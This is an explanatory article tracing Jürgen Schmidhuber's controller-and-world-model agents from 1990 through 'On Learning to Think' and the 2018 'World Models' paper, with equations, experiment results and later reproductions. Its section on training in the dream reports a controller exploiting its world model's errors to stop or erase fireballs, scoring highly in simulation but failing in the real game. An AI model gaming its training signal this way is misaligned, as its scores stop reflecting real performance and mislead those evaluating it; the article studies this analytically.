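# Jürgen Schmidhuber's recurrent world models, from 1990 to the 2018 "World Models" paper

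## The 1990 system that learned through a model of its world

In artificial intelligence, a world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen next from past events and the agent's actions. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, proposed an agent made of two neural networks: a controller (C), which chooses the agent's actions, and a world model (M), which predicts the agent's next inputs, including reward. He returned to this pairing in "On Learning to Think" in 2015 and, with David Ha, in "World Models" in 2018. Many later agents plan or learn with a model of this kind, and researchers still disagree about how much credit he deserves for this.

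The series began with the technical report "Making the world differentiable", and Schmidhuber described the same algorithm in conference papers of the period. A differentiable world is useful because of how networks ordinarily learn.

### Why the environment gets in the way

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. In ordinary supervised training, each example comes with the right output. The training program measures the network's error and computes how fast that error would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates form the gradient, and moving every weight a small step against it reduces the error. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the error through each stage of the calculation, multiplying rates of change.

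*Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) defines reinforcement learning as a setting in which a teacher only occasionally indicates whether the system is in a desirable state, and gives no information about how to reach one. For example, a robot that falls over receives a penalty but not the motor commands that would have kept it upright, and the mistake may have happened many steps earlier.

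A weight in C affects the action, the action affects the environment, and the environment returns a penalty, so in principle a gradient could still show how each weight affects the penalty. But backpropagation needs a derivative at every stage, meaning the rate at which the stage's output changes with its input, and the environment doesn't provide one. Pushing a cart shows where it rolls, but not how much further it would have rolled with a slightly harder push. Every stage inside a neural network has a derivative, so once M imitates the environment tolerably well, its derivatives can replace the missing ones.

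Some tasks are also difficult because the current input lacks information the agent needs. A photograph of a pole balanced on a cart shows the pole's angle but not how it is swinging, so it doesn't determine the right push. Researchers now call such tasks partially observable ("non-Markovian" in the 1990 papers), and an agent can cope with them only by remembering earlier inputs. A recurrent neural network can do this because its connections form loops that feed activity from one moment back into the network at the next, so traces of old inputs survive. Both C and M in the 1990 system are recurrent.

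### How the two networks learn

Schmidhuber's paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, written for the machine-learning conference NIPS, gives the full algorithm. C receives reward through a few special input units for "pain" and "pleasure", alongside the ordinary inputs from its sensors. Each of these special units has a fixed desired value, which is zero for pain units.

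M receives C's current input and action and predicts C's next input. Write y_i(t) for the activation of input unit i at time t, and ŷ_i(t) for M's prediction of it. M minimises

E_M = Σ_t Σ_i (y_i(t) − ŷ_i(t))²

where i runs over all the input units, pain and pleasure among them. C minimises

E_C = Σ_t Σ_i (c_i − r_i(t))²

where i runs over the pain and pleasure units only, r_i(t) is the actual activation and c_i the desired one.

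M has to predict how a push changes the cart's position, as well as predicting pain, because the new position may lead to a crash twenty steps later. Without a model of that change, the system can't trace the crash back to the push.

At every time step the system goes through the same cycle:

1. C computes an action from its current input and from what its loops retain of earlier ones.
2. The agent carries out the action, and the environment produces a new input.
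3. M, which has C's last input and its action but not the new input, predicts the new input.
4. The program adjusts M's weights to improve the prediction, and C's weights to bring the pain and pleasure units closer to their desired values.

The program keeps a running record of how each unit's activation depends on each weight, so it doesn't have to store earlier time steps or wait for an episode to end.

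Step 4 mixes reality and model in a particular way. The change in a weight w of C is

Δw = α_C Σ_k (c_k − y_k) · ∂ŷ_k/∂w

where α_C is C's learning rate and k runs over the pain and pleasure units. The error, c_k − y_k, comes from the real environment. Only the derivative comes from M. So M can misjudge how much something will hurt and still be useful, as long as it is right about whether a change in the action would raise or lower the pain. The real inputs then replace M's predictions before the next step, which keeps M's errors from piling up. Hochreiter (1990), in *Implementierung und Anwendung eines ‘neuronalen’ Echtzeit-Lernalgorithmus für reaktive Umgebungen*, a student report on programming the system, singles out this use of the measured error as the main reason C can improve even under a bad model.

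A toy case with one weight shows how the gradient passes through the model. Suppose C outputs the action a = w for every input, and M has learned that action a leads to a pain of (0.8a − 0.4)². To keep the arithmetic short, C minimises this predicted pain directly, without squaring it again. At w = 0, the predicted pain is 0.16. Differentiating M's prediction with respect to the action gives 2 × (0.8a − 0.4) × 0.8, which is −0.64 at a = 0. Differentiating C's action with respect to w gives 1. The gradient is the product, −0.64, so increasing w reduces the predicted pain. With a learning rate of 0.5, w moves from 0 to 0.32 and the predicted pain falls to (0.256 − 0.4)², about 0.02. A second step raises w to about 0.44 and reduces the predicted pain to below 0.003. Further steps bring w closer to 0.5, where M predicts no pain.

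C reached 0.5 without being given it as the target. But 0.5 is only where M predicts that pain vanishes. If real pain vanishes at a = 0.3, the first step overshoots and later steps move a further from 0.3, until M learns to predict pain more accurately.

### What was new in 1990

The idea of training a controller through a model predates Schmidhuber's 1990 algorithm, and he did not claim at the time to have invented it. In his overview, he presents the algorithm as an extension of work by Werbos, Jordan, Munro, Nguyen and Widrow, and Robinson and Fallside, who had all described the basic principle "with different degrees of generality".

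According to Hochreiter, Munro used two networks without loops in 1987. He first trained the model on random inputs, then froze it and sent the controller's error back through it. Hochreiter credits Robinson and Fallside with introducing recurrent networks and letting the controller and model learn at the same time, though they merged the two into a single network. In both systems the model predicted only reward, whereas Jordan's model predicted all of the controller's inputs.

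Each ingredient had some precedent, but the combination was new: two separate, fully recurrent networks that run continually, with M predicting every input. This was a real advance because it gave error signals a complete path back through the modeled environment in tasks that need memory. In *Deep Learning*, a retrospective he has kept revising into 2026, Schmidhuber (2019) draws a sharper contrast by comparing his recurrent system with earlier ones built from networks without loops for fully observable environments. He does not include Robinson and Fallside in that comparison.

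### Learning in turn or together

The algorithm has two versions. In the sequential version, M first learns from randomly chosen examples of interaction with the environment, and its weights then stay fixed while C learns. In the parallel version, M and C learn at the same time.

The sequential version is safer, but its random examples have to cover every combination of input and action. Hochreiter points out that many of these combinations are irrelevant to the task or never occur in practice. A frozen M also fails once the environment changes much. In the parallel version, M's training concentrates on the situations that C brings about, and M can adapt to a changing environment, but parallel training also introduces faults that Schmidhuber lists in the NIPS paper.

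First, M may be wrong, in which case C follows a wrong gradient. Schmidhuber says that if M's error always went to zero, C would eventually follow the gradient of a perfect model. He concedes, without offering a solution, that M's error may not go to zero, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. This is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though far better settings exist.

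Schmidhuber's other, better defence, which he argues in the overview, is that C needs only a gradient that tends to point within ninety degrees of the true one. He supports this with an experiment. He and his student Huber placed an object on a field of 512 by 512 pixels and gave C an artificial retina of about 40 input units, sharp in the centre and blurred at the edge, which C could shift and rotate. C had to bring a chosen detail of the object into focus in about 30 moves, and its only information about the goal was what the retina should register at the end. M could not predict what lay outside the retina's view and often erred, but C still learned correct sequences of movements.

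M can also forget what it has learned. When C's behaviour leads to new situations, training M on them can overwrite the weights that stored its knowledge of earlier ones.

A worse problem is deadlock, in which a faulty M may cause C to repeat one action forever. M then learns to predict the results of that action perfectly but learns nothing about the alternatives, so nothing corrects C. Hochreiter considered this the biggest problem of the parallel version. He advised giving C a lower learning rate than M, because otherwise C's weights grow large while M is still useless, and large weights are slow to change.

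Schmidhuber's own remedy was "adaptive randomness". Each output of C becomes a pair of units that set the mean and spread of a random draw. Both units learn by gradient descent, so C learns how much to experiment as well as what to do. When Schmidhuber and Huber trained both networks together on the retina task, they found that C needed its outputs randomised in this way.

The most serious limit is that, according to Schmidhuber, gradient descent is not practical when long time lags separate actions from their consequences. Hochreiter explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis. As Schmidhuber recounts it, error signals sent back through a typical recurrent network either shrink rapidly or grow out of bounds. The method also required a lot of computation. For a network of n units, the computation at each time step grows as n⁴, so doubling the number of units multiplies it by sixteen. This partly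 explains why the 1990 networks were so small.

### Planning and curiosity

M has one output unit for each of C's input units, so a prediction can take the place of a real input. Give M's prediction to C, let C respond, pass the response to M, and the pair can run several steps ahead before the agent moves. The predicted pain along the way then shows how to alter the actions. Schmidhuber (1990), in *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*, investigated this look-ahead planning and compared it with temporal difference methods, which learn a running estimate of future reward instead. (The 2018 system went further and trained C on M's predictions in place of the real environment.)

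Other researchers were then moving towards planning for their own reasons. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, from the same NIPS volume, Thrun, Möller and Linden grant that a controller trained through a model acts very fast once trained, but they raise two objections to the training. The first is that controllers of the type Jordan and Munro built do not consider the future explicitly, so the model has to encode future effects directly. The second is that the controller's learning always lags behind the model's. Schmidhuber's M avoids part of the first objection because it predicts the next input and can be run forward from there, but the second applies in full.

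Another weakness is that M learns only from what C happens to do. The 1990 idea was to address this with a curiosity reward, which gives C extra reward whenever M's prediction is wrong. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber describes M as having an additional output that learned to predict M's own error, and C as having the goal of activating that output. C therefore seeks out situations that M predicts badly. As M learns from them, its error falls, the reward shrinks, and C moves on, or in Schmidhuber's word gets "bored". His 2019 review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, describes this as a contest in which "the loss of M is the gain of C".

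The scheme works well when everything in the environment can eventually be learned, but it can fail badly when the environment contains real randomness, because M's error there never falls. The usual illustration is an agent stuck in front of a television that shows white noise. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding C for improvement in M's predictions instead of for M's errors, so that C gets no reward for observing noise. In a test world with 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, M's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times as fast as under random exploration. That agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, so the result supports the revised reward but is little evidence about the use of gradients through a model.

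### The experiments

Two students in Munich, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, ran the three experiments in the NIPS paper. All are small, and none tests planning or curiosity.

The first task was to behave like a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit. C received pain whenever its output was wrong, but no other information about the correct output. C had three non-input units and M had four, and they learned in parallel, with learning rates of 0.1 for C and 1.0 for M. In 20 of 30 runs, the system found an acceptable solution within a million time steps. This shows that the system can learn a task that requires memory using a learned M and only pain as feedback. But learning was slow, since a third of the runs failed to solve a one-bit problem in that time. According to Schmidhuber, this is slower than supervised learning because the system has to discover the gradient for itself.

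Pole balancing was the harder test. A pole stands on a cart that moves along a track, and C has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart. Earlier versions of the task supplied the velocities of the cart and pole, but C received only the cart's position and the pole's angle, and had to infer the velocities from memory. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, and some from favourable starting positions lasted more than 3,000, but the system never learned to balance the pole indefinitely.

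These figures come from the best runs, in which M was what Schmidhuber calls a "perfect model" instead of a learned network. It consisted of hand-written equations of motion, through which the program computed C's gradients. The figures therefore show that a recurrent controller can learn to balance without being given velocities if it has an exact model to learn through. Schmidhuber gives no separate figures for a learned M, so the two can't be compared.

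The third experiment produced the paper's most impressive result but relied least on recurrence, because C received the velocities again and did not need memory. It tested an extension in which M predicts the discounted sum of all future pain, separately for each kind. A component that estimates future reward or pain is known as a critic, and earlier critics had produced a single number. This one had four outputs, one for collisions with each end of the track and one for the pole falling to each side. In each of five runs, the system reached its first trial of more than 30,000 steps after at most 750 failures. Anderson's 1986 system had needed more than 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps on the same task.

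### A re-implementation in 2026

In 2026, the GitHub group cybertronai published *pole-balance-non-markov*, which does use a learned M for the velocity-free pole. It pairs a recurrent C of 16 hidden units with a recurrent M of 32. M first learns from 600 episodes of random actions. C then learns from the gradient through M over sequences of 50 predicted steps. Afterwards, M trains again on fresh data that includes the current C's behaviour. The program runs three such rounds in about nine seconds on a laptop.

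At the default settings, one of ten runs, each with different random starting weights, reached 1,000 steps, and it balanced the pole for that long in all 30 test episodes. Seven of the ten averaged at least 100 steps, and a fourth or fifth round of training improved some of the others.

The set-up is easier than the original in two respects. First, M is retrained repeatedly; without this, cybertronai found that balancing stalled at around 150 steps. The group describes the retraining as a departure from a single pass in 1990, which is true of the sequential version, but in the parallel version M never stopped learning. Second, C is penalised at every step for any tilt of the pole or drift of the cart, so there is always a gradient to follow, whereas the 1990 system received a pain signal only at failure. According to cybertronai, learning from pain at failure alone converges far more slowly,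 and the group still plans to test it properly. So far, there is good evidence that a controller can learn to balance from positions alone through a learned model, though not reliably, and not yet from the sparse signal that Schmidhuber's students used.

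## The 2015 proposal for a controller that questions its model

The 1990 agent could plan by running M forward to see where its actions would lead. In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber (2015) keeps the two networks but argues that this is a poor way to use a world model. The agent has to simulate the future one moment at a time and start again for every alternative course of action. People seem to plan with a few useful abstractions and ignore other details.

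In an October 2026 talk in Tokyo, reported by Sakana AI (2026), a company he advises, he illustrated the point with a trip to Paris. Someone planning the trip thinks about calling a taxi, getting to the airport and checking in, without simulating the hand movement that picks up the phone. Simulating a twelve-hour journey in one-millisecond steps would take 43 million predictions for just one version of the trip.

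Noise makes this worse. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball rolls to position −1 or +1 with equal probability. A prediction p has an average squared error of ½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1, which is smallest at p = 0, where the ball never goes. Sampling many possible futures can help in some noisy environments, but it requires even more step-by-step simulation. Errors also build up in long simulations because each prediction becomes the input for the next, though Schmidhuber's 2015 complaint is about noise and the amount of computation.

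### A model that compresses everything

In the 2015 design, M has to compress the agent's entire history of inputs, actions and rewards. Prediction helps with this because the agent doesn't need to separately store anything that M predicts correctly. For example, a video of a hundred falling apples takes up much less space once M has learned how things fall.

M's training tries to minimise the sum

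bits_M + bits_H

where bits_M is the number of bits needed to describe M itself, and bits_H is the number needed to record where the history departs from M's predictions. An error to which the coding scheme assigns probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so an error with a probability of one in two costs one bit and an error with a probability of one in 1,024 costs ten. The first term prevents cheating. A huge network could memorise pure noise and make bits_H tiny, but its own description would then be very long. The training program adds and removes units as the history grows, and keeps a change only if the total falls.

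The agent stores everything, including failed trials, because data that looks like noise now may later turn out to contain regularities. M would typically be a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to carry error signals across long time lags. The 1990 networks could not do this.

Schmidhuber also uses compression to explain mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. The two events have a lot in common, so a network that saves space will use the same units for both. He offers no test of this explanation.

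C and M take turns learning. M's weights stay fixed while C acts and learns from reward. M then trains on the longer history in what Schmidhuber calls a "sleep phase", and the cycle repeats. This avoids the instability of the parallel version of 1990, which trained both at once. C can also earn a curiosity reward, this time for actions whose results help M compress the history better.

### How C learns to ask

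In the simplest version, C receives M's internal activity as extra input. M already stores what matters from the past, so C can be as simple as a single layer of weights with no memory of its own. The experiments in *World Models* (2018) test only this version.

The full version, which Schmidhuber presents as a main contribution of the paper, adds connections in both directions. Leaving out some options, the two networks then change from one moment to the next as follows:

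M(t+1) = f_M(C(t), M(t), w_M)

C(t+1) = f_C(w_C, C(t), M(t), sense(t))

Here C(t) and M(t) are the networks' current activity, sense(t) is the input from the environment, and w_C and w_M are the weights. The new connections belong to C, so their weights are part of w_C and change as C learns, while w_M stays fixed. A query is a pattern of activity that C feeds into M, and the answer is the activity C reads back from M. A special unit lets C temporarily cut M off from the environment and use it only for "thinking".

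C learns from reward alone which queries are useful and what the answers mean, by methods that need only a score for each attempt. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, tries many variants of w_C and keeps those that get the most reward. This is very different from the 1990 approach, in which C learned from the gradient through the model. M no longer has to be a good predictor, because C can learn which parts of it to rely on. But without M's derivatives, C lacks detailed information about how to change each weight.

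In the Paris trip example, M might contain a unit that stays active whenever the agent is at an airport. C could switch that unit on directly and see which other units become active, perhaps those associated with boarding a plane. This would skip the thousands of inputs that normally come in between. Schmidhuber expects LSTM networks to develop units that stay active this long, and C to discover such shortcuts, but neither is guaranteed.

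### Why a short program might be enough

The case for learned queries comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For an object q, this length is called the Kolmogorov complexity, K(q). The conditional version, K(q | p), is the length of the shortest program that produces q when given p. If p and q have a lot in common, K(q | p) is much smaller than K(q). Schmidhuber calls K(q | p) the "mutual information", but that term usually means the difference, K(q) − K(q | p).

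In the agent, p is M and q is a program that solves C's task. Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 50 bits if it can call M. A blind search through programs of the right length then has 2^50 candidates instead of 2^1000. At a billion candidates per second, the 50-bit search takes about thirteen days, while the 1,000-bit search could not finish in any practical amount of time.

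The theory also requires the short program to be fast, because the argument relies on a universal search, a method that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. Finding a program of n bits takes roughly 2^n times as long as running it, so a short program that needs a million years of M's computation is useless.

Schmidhuber's example is a robot that has to learn to put toys into boxes. M has already learned to compress videos of people doing this. Human arms differ from the robot's, but M may contain detectors for typical movements of hands and elbows, and learning to use them might take C less time than learning the whole task from scratch.

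The argument is sound, but it shows only that a short program may exist. Universal search is guaranteed to find such a program if one exists, but C would learn by evolution or a similar method, which has no such guarantee. Two settings of C's weights can be equally simple to describe while one is far harder to reach, because every small step towards it lowers the reward. Good compression also doesn't ensure that M holds the right information. A warning light that fills three pixels adds almost nothing to the size of a video, so M can compress the video well and still omit the light, even if the task depends on it.

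If M turns out to be useless, C in principle loses little, because it can set its connections to M to zero. In a search over bit strings, one extra bit meaning "ignore M" only doubles the number of candidates. In a real network, a useless M could hinder the search more, since each added connection is another weight to get right. This is a serious concern because, according to Schmidhuber, direct evolution works for networks with a few hundred or a thousand weights. His group had evolved a controller with over a million weights that drove a simulated car from video, but only by searching for a compact description of the weights instead of the weights directly.

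*On Learning to Think* contains no experiments, and Schmidhuber leaves the results to later papers. Its ideas come from a grant proposal he submitted in the fall of 2014. The closest evidence he cites is his earlier work on ordinary programs, where reusing code from previous solutions made the search for solutions to harder problems a thousand times faster. That supports the general principle, but it doesn't show that one neural network can learn to extract what it needs from another.

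### One network instead of two

*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) merges C and M into a single recurrent network, ONE, which both acts and predicts. Because learning by trial and error is much harder than learning to imitate a known correct output, ONE uses trial and error as little as possible.

When a new task arrives, a copy of ONE learns it by trial and error. To keep the search small, the program can freeze the copy's existing weights and train only a few added units. Once the copy succeeds, the original ONE learns to reproduce the successful actions by gradient descent on recorded data. At the same time, it trains on recordings of its older skills so that it doesn't forget them, and it learns to predict the inputs in all the recordings, including those of failed attempts. This retraining requires no further action in the environment. Researchers call this kind of transfer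 between networks distillation, and Schmidhuber traces his version to a system he built in 1991.

This division of labour could help, for example, in learning to follow spoken commands. Evolution is unlikely to produce a network that understands the command "go to the north-east corner of the maze". But one copy can learn to go to the north-east corner every time, ignoring any spoken commands, and a later copy can learn to go to the north-west corner. ONE then has recordings of both trips and the matching commands, and can use supervised training to learn which command goes with which corner.

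The design also handles unhelpful knowledge better than the 2015 proposal. An untrained network works on each new task alongside the copy of ONE, for an equal amount of time. If ONE's earlier learning hinders the search, the untrained network can still find the solution, in about twice the time a search from scratch would have taken.

The trial-and-error step remains the difficult part, because ONE has nothing to imitate until a copy has solved the task. Schmidhuber reports no experiments here either, so it is unclear how often adding a few units would be enough.

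### The comparison with chain-of-thought reasoning

Schmidhuber now calls the 2015 controller a "reinforcement learning prompt engineer". A prompt engineer words requests to a language model, a network trained to predict text, to get better answers. In an early 2025 post on X, which Pluimers (2025) reproduces in *Jürgen Schmidhuber on X*, he wrote that the new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used elements of both the 2015 and the 2018 designs, and called it "a distilled chain of thought system". Boston Global Forum's *Learning to Think* (2025) also credits the 2015 paper with anticipating chain-of-thought models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

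DeepSeek-R1 began as an ordinary language model. In the next stage of training for such models, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, the model attempts problems in mathematics, coding and science that have known solutions, and gets a reward when its chain of steps leads to a correct answer. Nobody shows it which steps to take. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for labelling its account of how it reached an answer, and later for keeping to one language, because an earlier version had mixed English and Chinese.

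DeepSeek's approach does resemble the 2015 proposal. In both, a network first learns a great deal by learning to predict. Reward then teaches the system how to use that knowledge, and the system can compute for a while before answering. DeepSeek's success is also good evidence for the premise behind the information-theoretic argument. A network with random weights would almost never find a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem by chance, so it would have almost no reward to learn from, while a network that already predicts mathematical text succeeds often enough to improve.

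But the mechanism is different. In the 2015 design, M stays fixed while a separate, much smaller C learns to send it patterns of activity. A reasoning model is usually one network that trains on its own text, and the reward changes the same weights that hold its knowledge. It has no separate controller to do the prompting, so "prompt engineer" fits the 2015 design better than it fits DeepSeek-R1.

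ONE is a closer match because it is a single network that learns successful behaviour from recordings. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output, and for one of them this worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly. However, ONE learns new skills in a copy of the network and then transfers them back, whereas R1's reward training changes the language model directly. Schmidhuber deserves credit for describing the general approach years earlier, but the resemblance doesn't show that DeepSeek took anything from his papers, and he had not shown that either design worked.

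In the notes to The Information Bottleneck's June 2026 podcast *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), Schmidhuber describes language models as very good at prediction, but says that acting in the world takes a controller that plans with a world model. Sakana AI reports that David Ha, who runs the company, described a plan at the Tokyo event to train a language model for agents and a world model that would work together on difficult tasks, and said it was not very different from Schmidhuber's C and M.

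## The 2018 agent trained inside its own simulation

Schmidhuber's proposals of 2015 and early 2018 included no experiments. In March 2018 he and David Ha, then a researcher at Google Brain, published *World Models*, which tests a simplified version of the C and M pairing on two video games. Their agent learned one of the games by practising only in a simulation that M had learned to produce. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), reports the same results but calls the simulation a "generated environment" instead of a "dream".

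### Three networks, trained one after another

The artificial retina of 1990 had about 40 inputs, whereas a video frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 12,288. The 2018 agent therefore needs a third network, V (for vision), to compress each frame before M and C use it.

V is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a frame into a short list of numbers called the latent code, z, and its decoder tries to rebuild the frame from z. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt frames, so z has to keep the information the decoder needs. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in z, and the program draws the number at random from the matching bell curve, while a penalty keeps each curve close to a standard one. This helps V handle the slightly unrealistic codes that M later produces. The code has 32 numbers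 in the racing game and 64 in the shooting game.

M is an LSTM that takes the current code z_t and action a_t and outputs a probability distribution over the next code, P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t), rather than a single prediction. Its activity, h_t, carries information from earlier frames. M describes each number in the next code with a mixture of five bell curves. For the ball that rolls to −1 or +1, it could put half the probability near each position, which suits a game in which a monster either fires or doesn't.

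C is a single layer of weights:

a_t = W_c [z_t h_t] + b_c

Here [z_t h_t] is the latent code and M's activity joined into one list, W_c is a table of weights, and b_c holds one constant for each control. In the racing game, the list has 32 + 256 numbers and the car has three controls (steering, accelerator and brake), so C has (32 + 256) × 3 + 3 = 867 parameters. V and M together have about 4.8 million.

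C is this small because it is trained with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which works well only up to a few thousand weights. CMA-ES draws candidate settings of C's weights from a normal distribution, tests each in the game, and shifts the distribution towards the candidates that scored best. It also adapts the distribution's shape to reflect which weights are worth changing together. V and M can be much larger because they learn by backpropagation from recordings, without any reward.

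### Learning to drive

In the racing game, the agent sees the track from above. The track's tiles are worth 1,000 points in total, and the agent loses 0.1 points per frame, so a car that visits every tile in 900 frames scores 910. Each game has a new random track, and the agent passes if it averages 900 over 100 tracks. In his notes on reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), Ha writes that he could consistently score above 800 himself by driving very carefully, but not above 900.

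Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained V on the frames and then M on the resulting codes and actions. Then they trained C in the real game, keeping V and M fixed. Their table compares the full agent with versions that lack M and with earlier methods, including DQN and A3C, two standard deep-learning methods that learn to act without a world model. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation.

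| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 343 ± 18 |
| A3C, continuous controls | 591 ± 45 |
| A3C, discrete controls | 652 ± 10 |
| Best on the public leaderboard | 838 ± 11 |
| V without M | 632 ± 251 |
| V without M, larger C | 788 ± 141 |
| V and M | 906 ± 21 |

The car wobbled and missed sharp corners without M. Adding M made the agent the first known to pass, though only narrowly, with an average score of 900.46 over 1,024 tracks. Training C took 1,800 generations, each testing 64 candidates on 16 tracks, for a total of about 1.8 million games.

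### How much prediction helped the driving

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to prediction. M's activity contains information about what is coming, which C can use to react immediately, like a racing driver who anticipates a bend without consciously planning. But removing M takes away both its forecasts and the agent's only memory. C can't determine the car's speed from a single code, so it would drive worse without M even if the forecasts were useless.

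Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018), in *Reproducing "World Models"*, separated the effect of M's predictions from that of its memory by leaving M's weights at their random starting values. An untrained M can't predict the next frame, but it still has a memory. With V trained as usual, their agent scored 870 ± 120 with an untrained M and 860 ± 120 with a trained one. They suggest that even a random M retains enough about the car's motion for C to drive well.

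Both scores are below 906, and the three researchers attributed the shortfall to having less computing power for CMA-ES. (A later reproduction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *World Models — CarRacing-v3*, reached 915.9 with a trained M and the same 867-weight controller.) A trained M is unlikely to have supplied the last few dozen points, because Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*, scored 902 ± 21 with fixed random weights in both the vision and memory networks. They trained only a linear controller, using CMA-ES. Their agent differed from the 2018 agent in more than training, since its random networks were carefully scaled and passed on 512 visual features instead of 32, but its score shows that an agent can pass the task without learning to predict anything.

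Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, used the 2018 architecture and found that evolving C alone failed when V and M had random weights. They then evolved all three parts together, selecting only for driving score. After 1,200 generations the agent scored 903 ± 72. They never trained the memory network to predict, but its activity changed most near corners, where anticipation is most useful.

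In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) got something closer to prediction to emerge by hiding most of the frames from the agent and letting a second network fill the gaps. They trained both networks only to increase the score. The agent could still get round the track when it saw 30% of the frames, and the second network had learned to anticipate some bends.

These results leave little doubt that M helped mainly as a memory in the racing game. C needed information about how the car was moving, and explicitly training M to predict was only one way to provide it.

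### Training in the dream

The second experiment required a trained M. It used *Take Cover*, a scenario based on the game *Doom*, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent dodges by moving left or right. The agent earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, which is about a minute. The pass mark is an average of 750 points over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber again recorded 10,000 random games and trained V and M on them. This time M also predicted whether the agent would die in the next frame, which gave it everything needed to stand in for the game. At each step of the dream:

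1. C chooses an action from the current latent code and M's activity.
2. M gives a distribution over the next code and a probability of death.
3. The program draws the next code at random from that distribution and ends the game if the probability of death is above 50%.

The drawn code becomes the input for the next step. The program doesn't have to render any images, so the agent needs V only when it moves to the real game. C has 1,088 weights here because it takes more of M's activity as input. Its single output selects left, right or stay.

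C trained entirely in the dream, where it averaged 918 steps. In the real game, where it had never practised, it averaged 1,092, well above the pass mark and the leaderboard's best of 820. According to *world models experiments*, the whole *Doom* experiment takes less than a day on rented machines, while reaching 900 in the racing game might take weeks, partly because C has to practise in the game itself.

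M's simulation was far from exact, and couldn't even keep track of the number of monsters. But M had learned that walls stop the agent, that several fireballs can be in the air at once, and that being hit can end the game. This was enough for C to learn to survive.

### How the controller exploited the dream

In early attempts, C moved in ways that stopped the dream's monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, C could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither strategy works in the real game. Scoring well in the dream by using M's errors is called model exploitation.

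Training makes such errors easy for C to find. M is reliable only in situations that resemble its recordings, but C's actions can lead to other situations, and evolution keeps any version of C that scores well in them. C also reads M's internal activity, which *World Models* compares to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The 1990 system measured its errors in the real environment, but in the dream M also produces the score, so nothing corrects C when M is wrong.

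To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the dream less predictable. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draws from M's distribution are. The program divides the logarithm of each bell curve's weight by τ and rescales the weights to add up to one. It also widens the curves when τ is above 1 and narrows them when τ is below 1.

Suppose M predicts a 10% chance that a monster will fire. At a temperature of τ = 1, that chance stays the same, and at τ = 1.15 it rises to about 13%. At τ = 0.1 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion, so the monster almost never fires. The table gives the average number of steps survived by agents trained at different temperatures.

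| Temperature τ | In the dream | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, C nearly always survived to the end of the dream, but in the real game it did no better than random moves, which average a score of 210. Adding randomness makes M's errors harder to rely on, because a movement that extinguishes one fireball may fail to extinguish the next, but it doesn't correct them. Too much randomness also hurts, because C then sometimes dies in the dream whatever it does. At 1.30, the agent's real score was lower than at 1.15 but much steadier.

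Dream scores can't be used to choose the best temperature τ, because they fall steadily as τ rises, while real scores rise and then fall. Researchers have to test the trained agents in the real environment, which is easy with *Doom* but could be expensive or dangerous with a robot.

Researchers have not solved the underlying problem. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair world models, still calls model exploitation the "central vulnerability" of learning with a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one way of acting scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. By this definition, M was exploitable if extinguishing fireballs scored higher in it than dodging them. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large enough range of possible behaviours. Under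 a looser definition, it derives a "safe horizon", a number of steps within which an agent can avoid the problem.

However, M's errors do little harm unless they change which actions are best. In another experiment by Freeman and colleagues, a controller trained entirely inside a faulty model learned to swing up a pole and balance it at a slant. On the real system, it still swung the pole up and balanced it for a while.

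### How demanding the *Doom* game was

The transfer from dream to game is the paper's most important result, but a score of 1,092 is weaker evidence of M's accuracy than it seems. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) evolved an agent that averaged 931 while ignoring the fireballs. It watched the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side. The monsters aim at the agent's current position, so constant movement helps it avoid their fireballs. An agent could learn that strategy in a dream that didn't simulate the fireballs' paths accurately. Nobody has shown that the 2018 agent used it, but reaching the pass mark alone doesn't rule it out.

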